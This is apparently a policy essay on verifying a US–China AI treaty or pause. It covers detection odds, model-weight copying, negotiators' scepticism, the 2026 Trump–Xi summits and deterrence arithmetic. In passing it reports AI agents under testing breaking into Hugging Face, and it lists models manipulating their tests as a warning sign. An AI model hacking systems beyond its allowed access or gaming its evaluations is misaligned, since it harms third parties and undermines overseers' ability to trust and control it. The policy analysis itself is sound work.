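No single method covers everything, so researchers propose combining several. One scheme has six largely independent layers. One is built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three rely on people. If each layer had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, and the layers were fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. But the three technical layers cover only machines that inspectors already know about. Against a hidden site, only the three layers that rely on people would work, and their combined chance would be about 78%.

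In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they were off. He says that he is not an expert and that he wrote partly with AI. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on for permitted work. On this view, immature technology makes an agreement more expensive but not impossible, because it is much easier to check that a data centre is using no power than to tell what a running one is doing.

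### Why late detection is worth less for software

If the risk of exposure is the same every month, a 95% chance of catching a cheat within a year means only a 54% chance within three months and about 23% within one.

The IAEA designs its inspections around a similar problem. It estimates how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon, and aims to detect the loss of enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb within about a month, so that other governments have time to respond. An AI inspectorate would need its own schedule, covering every step from the first suspicion to the response.

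Suppose a government secretly used 100,000 declared H100 chips for forbidden training while pretending to serve customers, and the model became dangerous at 10²⁷ operations. At MIRI's assumed speed, the run would take 117 days. If the other side needed 60 days to notice, 20 to confirm it, 14 to decide how to respond and 7 to act, it would stop the project with 16 days to spare. If better training methods cut the necessary computation by a fifth, the run would take 94 days and the response would come a week too late.

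Discovering a secret warhead late is bad but usually bearable. The other side can disperse its forces, build more weapons or look for the warhead it missed, which does not become more powerful in the meantime.

A trained model is a file. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Bombing the data centre after training had finished might destroy the machines but leave a copy of the model. Somebody else could then run it elsewhere, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The people who trained the model would also still know how to train another.

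The model could also have been useful from the day it was finished, perhaps for finding weaknesses in foreign computer networks or designing better training methods, months before anyone discovered it. If it were a superintelligence that nobody could control, discovering it late would help nobody, including the government that had cheated.

For some red lines, slow detection is good enough. If a company sells chatbots that pose as humans, regulators can find out a year later, fine it and make it stop, and most of the harm ends there. Detection has to be faster for rules against building a system that can cause irreversible harm, so an inspectorate that is good enough for one kind of red line may be far too slow for another.

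### Proving a violation to other governments

An intelligence agency may be certain of a violation and still fail to persuade others. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, citing intercepted conversations and satellite pictures. He was wrong, and other governments would remember that if Washington accused China on similar evidence.

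Scientists traced CFC-11 to eastern China with measurements that other laboratories could check. Proof-based methods could give inspectors similarly checkable evidence. If a developer's saved model does not match the hash it handed over, any competent expert can see the mismatch without relying on a spy. Taps and meters are more open to dispute, because an accused government could claim that the other side had tampered with them. The two countries could address this by building the devices together and letting each side pick some at random to take apart before the rest are installed. Joint research of the kind that Shih and colleagues want would probably be most valuable here.

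China has been wary of letting other countries' suspicions lead to inspections. During the 1996 negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, it objected to inspections based on a single country's intelligence and wanted a high threshold for approving them. The treaty would require 30 votes on a 51-member council to approve an inspection, so an accuser would need to convince a majority of the members quickly. If an AI treaty had a similar rule, much of the available time could pass before inspectors arrived.

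### What negotiators expect

People who have negotiated arms control are sceptical. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which in 2024 published the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. In 2026 they interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and published "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to approve it.

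The Senate is an obstacle on the American side, but other Americans with experience of the subject are more worried about Beijing. Seth Center, who led the American delegation to talks on AI with China in Geneva in 2024, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese delegates were courteous but did not take the risks seriously and tried to gain a geopolitical advantage. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

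All of these witnesses come from one side of the negotiations. Center also thinks that since 2024 more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously, China's leaders have spoken about them more openly, and China has grown more confident because it has capable models of its own. He still suspects that Beijing may see American worries as a chance to sell its models around the world while the United States hesitates.

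Sullivan's view is hard to reconcile with NIPP's. If Beijing thinks American limits are a trap, it is unlikely to have a strong preference for AI arms control. Perhaps it likes broad declarations and distrusts specific limits, which would fit what Chinese officials say in public.

To measure the pessimism, Kimmel asked Americans who had taken part in official US–Chinese dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for talks on AI safety, and put the same questions to people involved in unofficial meetings between experts. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair security flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The officials have seen more agreements fail, which may make their judgement better,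 but they dealt mostly with diplomats rather than the Chinese scientists who now worry about AI. Kimmel thinks a treaty is unlikely in the near term.

Most of these doubts concern what Beijing wants, so better taps and meters would not remove them. But Kimmel also writes that China is reluctant to offer the transparency on which arms control depends, and here better tools would help, because methods that reveal less would require China to concede less.

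### An emergency deal after a disaster

The Harrises think an emergency agreement is more likely than a treaty. They expect a rogue AI system to cause deaths eventually. Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. He expects that after something like that, Trump would deal directly with Xi without waiting for the Senate. Trump would then need to be sure that China had stopped, and Harris says today's technology could not verify this.

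According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, nuclear talks between Washington and Moscow produced nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within a year the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline and ban some nuclear tests. China has never been through such a crisis, which the council gives as one reason Chinese leaders are sceptical of arms control.

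The test ban also shows what an emergency deal would probably look like. The Limited Test Ban Treaty covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted about seven a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would accept no more than three. Both countries went on testing underground for almost three decades. If Trump and Xi reached a deal in a hurry, they might agree to switch off the largest data centres, which satellites can watch, and leave smaller sites and research alone.

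A disaster could also drive the two countries apart. Each might blame the other, especially if nobody knew whose AI system was responsible. Kimmel recalls that China pulled back from talks after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect him.

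The Harrises want the United States to have its enforcement tools ready before the disaster, so that a deal made in a hurry could last. That would be sensible even if their scenario is unlikely, because monitoring equipment takes years to build and a panic might last only weeks.

### Wagman's agreed brakes

Wagman, a Harvard fellow who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that governments should agree in advance on when to slow down, rather than wait for a catastrophe. In her view, the two countries need only agree on a few disasters that neither wants and on the signs that one is approaching. They don't need to share values or set a permanent speed limit for AI. If those signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both sides would slow or pause specified work.

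This would save time, because the restrictions would take effect before the dangerous system existed. But a rival could see some of her proposed warning signs more easily than others.

| Warning sign | What the other country would need to see it |
|---|---|
| AI systems doing much more AI research on their own | Laboratory records and staff |
| Models trying harder to manipulate their tests | The test results, and the models themselves |
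| A sharp rise in dangerous biological or cyber abilities | Independent testing of the model |
| An unusual increase in computing power | Chip records, power meters and satellites |
| Practices that leave humans less able to see what AI is doing | Evaluators inside the laboratory |

Outsiders can see only the increase in computing power. A company would largely report the rest itself, and because those facts would force it to stop, it would have a strong incentive to report them late. Wagman accepts that evaluators inside companies do not solve the problem between rival states.

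Her answer is to give up on perfect verification and make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that compliance is the better choice. A simple calculation shows how much that requires. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses P if it is caught and stopped. If d is the probability of being caught, cheating does not pay as long as:

d > G ÷ (G + P)

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the penalty is as large as the gain, but the chance has to be at least 80% when the penalty is a quarter of the gain. The formula holds only if a government that is caught loses the gain. A government caught after it has finished its model keeps the gain and incurs the penalty, so it would still benefit from cheating whenever G is larger than P, as it usually would be for a decisive military advantage. Wagman's bargain therefore works only if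 d is the probability of detection before the model is finished.

Penalties that deter most countries may not deter the United States or China. Wagman chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering. The task force has no treaty, but its members review one another, and foreign banks may be unwilling to deal with a country on its blacklist. In 2016 it found that the United States did not comply with its rule on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to correct this in 2021, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies from it in March 2025. Neither the United States nor China has ever been on the blacklist.

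Governments may also see a violation and choose to do nothing. NIPP cites Germany after the First World War as a country that signed a disarmament treaty and evaded it. Allied inspectors living in Germany repeatedly reported what they found. Their governments wanted better relations with Berlin and withdrew the inspectors in 1927.

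## The Trump–Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The meetings only partly tested the objection that China would not comply, because neither leader publicly offered the other a limit on how capable AI may become. The two governments reached some smaller agreements, but their accounts of these differ most on the points with the least written documentation.

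### May and September: a dialogue and an incident channel

In Beijing, Trump and Xi established a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says an agreement to improve communication about AI risks came out of the May and September meetings. The specific arrangements, however, date from September.

Days before Xi's state visit of 23–25 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held about eight hours of talks in New York. They discussed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian comment piece. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the latest round of trade consultations had included a first dialogue on AI. Officials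 had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue under the trade mechanism, not the first overall. Handling trade and AI together can make it easier to exchange safety commitments for access to chips, but it also means a tariff dispute can delay the safety talks.

The two governments gave nearly the same account of the summit's results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two agreements but called the subject AI and put the next round "in November". Trump said Xi seemed to like the new name. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects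 the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. The Tribune points out that the 1963 hotline worked because Washington and Moscow both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have wanted to know at once whether it was an accident or an attack. Nothing made public so far would require Washington to tell Beijing, and OpenAI would have had reasons to say as little as possible.

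### November: military decisions and "joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The official Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability".

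The American version came mostly from interviews and a press conference the next day. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The leaders could put a shared principle in writing when they wanted to. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought".

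Without a written text, the two sides may later disagree about what they agreed to. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) observed that several informal US–Chinese deals had collapsed that year over such disagreements. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is narrower than what Bessent described, but it is stronger evidence because both governments published it.

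Bessent's account also contains two different rules. One requires human involvement in any military decision, which would bar a drone from choosing even a single target by itself. The other covers only major actions and would allow the drone to do so. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer approved the mission that morning. These distinctions matter to both armed forces. In September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must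 stay with people. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump's own announcement was vaguer. He told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but China's published account mentions no joint rules.

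This was still a change from before the September summit, when Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". He now faced growing technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His attack in Shenzhen on "globalist regulation" is consistent with the new promise, because he could reject worldwide rules and still make a deal with Xi alone.

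| Subject | American account | Chinese account | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (September) | To exchange views on risks and benefits, again by November | The same, again in November | Yes, in each government's account |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed | Yes, but without a public definition of an incident |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in military decisions, and no autonomy for major actions | AI in general should remain under human control | No, only the general Chinese wording |
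| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump and Xi will set some | More communication and coordination on safety | No |

The dialogue due in November may have been only the leaders' own conversation, as The Korea Times read the White House's wording. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by the end of November. The officials who met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November discussed farm trade, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

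### What a country that is behind gains from a freeze

After Xi left Washington in September, Trump told reporters why he thought China was interested in AI safety. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News. He put the lead at one to two years, while Epoch AI's estimate was seven months.

Trump's account of what Xi wanted is doubtful. A few days earlier, Trump had written that leaving super intelligence where it was "is China's position also", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. He admitted that he and Xi had not spent much time on the subject, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported. The published Chinese accounts contain no request for America to stop. Beijing complained far more specifically about American chip controls, and lifting those would help China develop AI faster.

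Even so, China might want a freeze for the reason Trump gave. A simple example with invented numbers shows when it would. Suppose that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 10 points to a country and losing costs it 10. If China has a 25% chance of winning, its average score from racing is:

0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5

America's average is +5. Suppose also that a freeze would leave China at −2, because it would stay behind in existing AI, and America at +2. China would then gain three points from a freeze and America would lose three. If the race carried no shared danger, Trump would be right to refuse a freeze.

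If the race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points, China's average from racing falls to 0.9 × (−5) − 10 = −14.5, and America's falls to −5.5. Both would do better with a freeze. In this example, America should prefer a freeze once the risk exceeds about 3%, even though it also helps China.

| Country | Chance of winning | Racing, if there is no danger | Racing, with a 10% risk of catastrophe | Freeze |
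|---|---|---|---|---|
| China today | 25% | −5 | −14.5 | −2 |
| America today | 75% | +5 | −5.5 | +2 |
| China after catching up | 75% | +5 | −5.5 | 0 |

The first row shows why China is more likely to sign when it is behind. China's lag also gives America leverage, because China should be willing to admit inspectors or declare its chips in exchange for a freeze. America can ask for the most while its lead is large.

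The last row shows why China might sign a freeze and later stop complying. China could catch up without breaking the freeze, by building power stations, making better chips and bringing its models up to the shared ceiling. If it then had a 75% chance of winning a new race, it would face roughly the choice that America faces now. Its government would be tempted to leave or cheat if it saw no danger, but would stay in if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 5%.

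Trump's suspicion is therefore a reason to negotiate an agreement with inspections and penalties while China still wants one. It is a reason to refuse to negotiate only for someone who also thinks the danger is negligible, as Trump does, at least in public.

A country that is behind may still oppose limits. India is much further behind than China, and its government has argued that AI rules must not freeze the gap in capability, according to The Tribune. China refuses to cap its nuclear arsenal while America's is larger. A country that expects to need AI for its economy or defence may consider permanent second place almost as bad as defeat. In the example, if a freeze were worth −8 to China instead of −2 and the race carried no danger, China would rather race even with only a 25% chance of winning.

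### The supply-chain declaration and the chip rule

While Trump and Xi prepared to meet in Shenzhen, Washington was working to keep its lead in AI. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the technology and infrastructure behind AI. According to Tseng of The Epoch Times, the partners were Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, and to help enforce one another's rules. The declaration does not name China, but a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings".

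At almost the same time, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in America are exempt. Singapore became subject to the rule within days of signing the declaration. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and Beijing had already threatened countermeasures.

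Bessent's department helped direct and write the rule, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report published by Mint. The official who had discussed incident notification with He Lifeng therefore shared responsibility for tightening the controls that Beijing most resents. Bessent saw no conflict, telling CNBC that the AI race and the rule on military decisions were "two very different" matters and that America "must stay ahead" in the race. He has a point about the military rule, since a general can keep a human involved without any company slowing its research. But the same argument would not work for a limit on training, which would directly restrain the race.

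Export controls could help or hinder an agreement. In the example above, anything that lowers China's chance of winning gives it more reason to want a freeze, and Washington could offer to lift the controls in return for inspections. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which would end that leverage. Trump acknowledged this on 20 November, saying of chips, "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". Bessent had noticed that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they were still allowed to buy.

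Trump also said that day that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. This would rule out part of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which American companies would build data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach.

### Which government was the obstacle

On the public record, the United States did more than China to block limits on AI in 2026. Trump said after the September summit that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", and in November that "whoever wins SI wins". He rejected worldwide regulation at the UN and again in Shenzhen. People who raise the China objection predict that Washington would offer limits and Beijing would refuse or cheat, but in 2026 Washington offered none for Beijing to refuse.

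This does not show that China would have accepted a serious limit. Xi's words committed his government to very little, and The Tribune describes Beijing as taking the high ground in its rhetoric while "conceding nothing on capability". Beijing has proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, which could set rules for governing AI. Xi promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. A body that China hosts might write rules that suit China, and creating it would not oblige any Chinese laboratory to train smaller models.

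Washington could find out more by proposing, for instance, that both countries declare their largest data centres and train no AI model above a ceiling somewhat higher than either has reached. If Beijing refused, the sceptics would have better evidence, and if it accepted, the debate would move on to inspections. America would give up little by making the offer, but Trump has no reason to make it because he calls the danger a hoax.

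Sceptics can still point out that the summits delivered little. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and does not know whom it can talk to. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat once the new Congress meets in January, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre is less pessimistic. He told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the two presidents.

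Some American campaigners for a ban do not want to wait for results from the summits. In late November, Representative Ansari reposted an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. She wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027" (VOA). The year's diplomacy gives her side a reason to start with the American government, since that is the one American voters can change. It gives less support to Tegmark's expectation that each government would restrain its own companies out of self-interest. Both presidents now say they want humans to stay in control of at least some AI, but neither has capped the training of more powerful models.

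### What 20 countries could do without the two powers

A few days before Xi arrived in Washington, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Tribune. The leaders of America and China did not sign, nor did those of India, Japan, South Korea or Britain.

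The leaders want companies to publish safety protocols, backed by compulsory testing and outside review. Governments would develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The leaders also asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. This goes further than anything Trump and Xi agreed to, because someone other than the developer would do the checking.

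The signatories could carry out much of this alone. They could bar companies from selling a model in their markets until independent testers had examined it, which would put pressure on American and Chinese developers. They could also agree on a definition of an incident. If 20 countries already used a workable one, American and Chinese officials might find it easier to adopt it than to negotiate their own.

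Foreign companies use data centres in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so either country, unlike most of the others, could require anyone who rents a large number of chips there to declare training runs and admit inspectors. Inspectors would get practice on real machines, and some of the customers might be American or Chinese.

But none of this would reach a model that a company trained in America or China and kept for its own use, and those two countries have most of the world's computing power.

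Washington also has leverage over some of the coalition's members. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco declaration too, and they depend on American chips for their data centres. If the coalition tried to impose tests that the White House opposed, those three governments would have to consider whether they might lose access to the chips.
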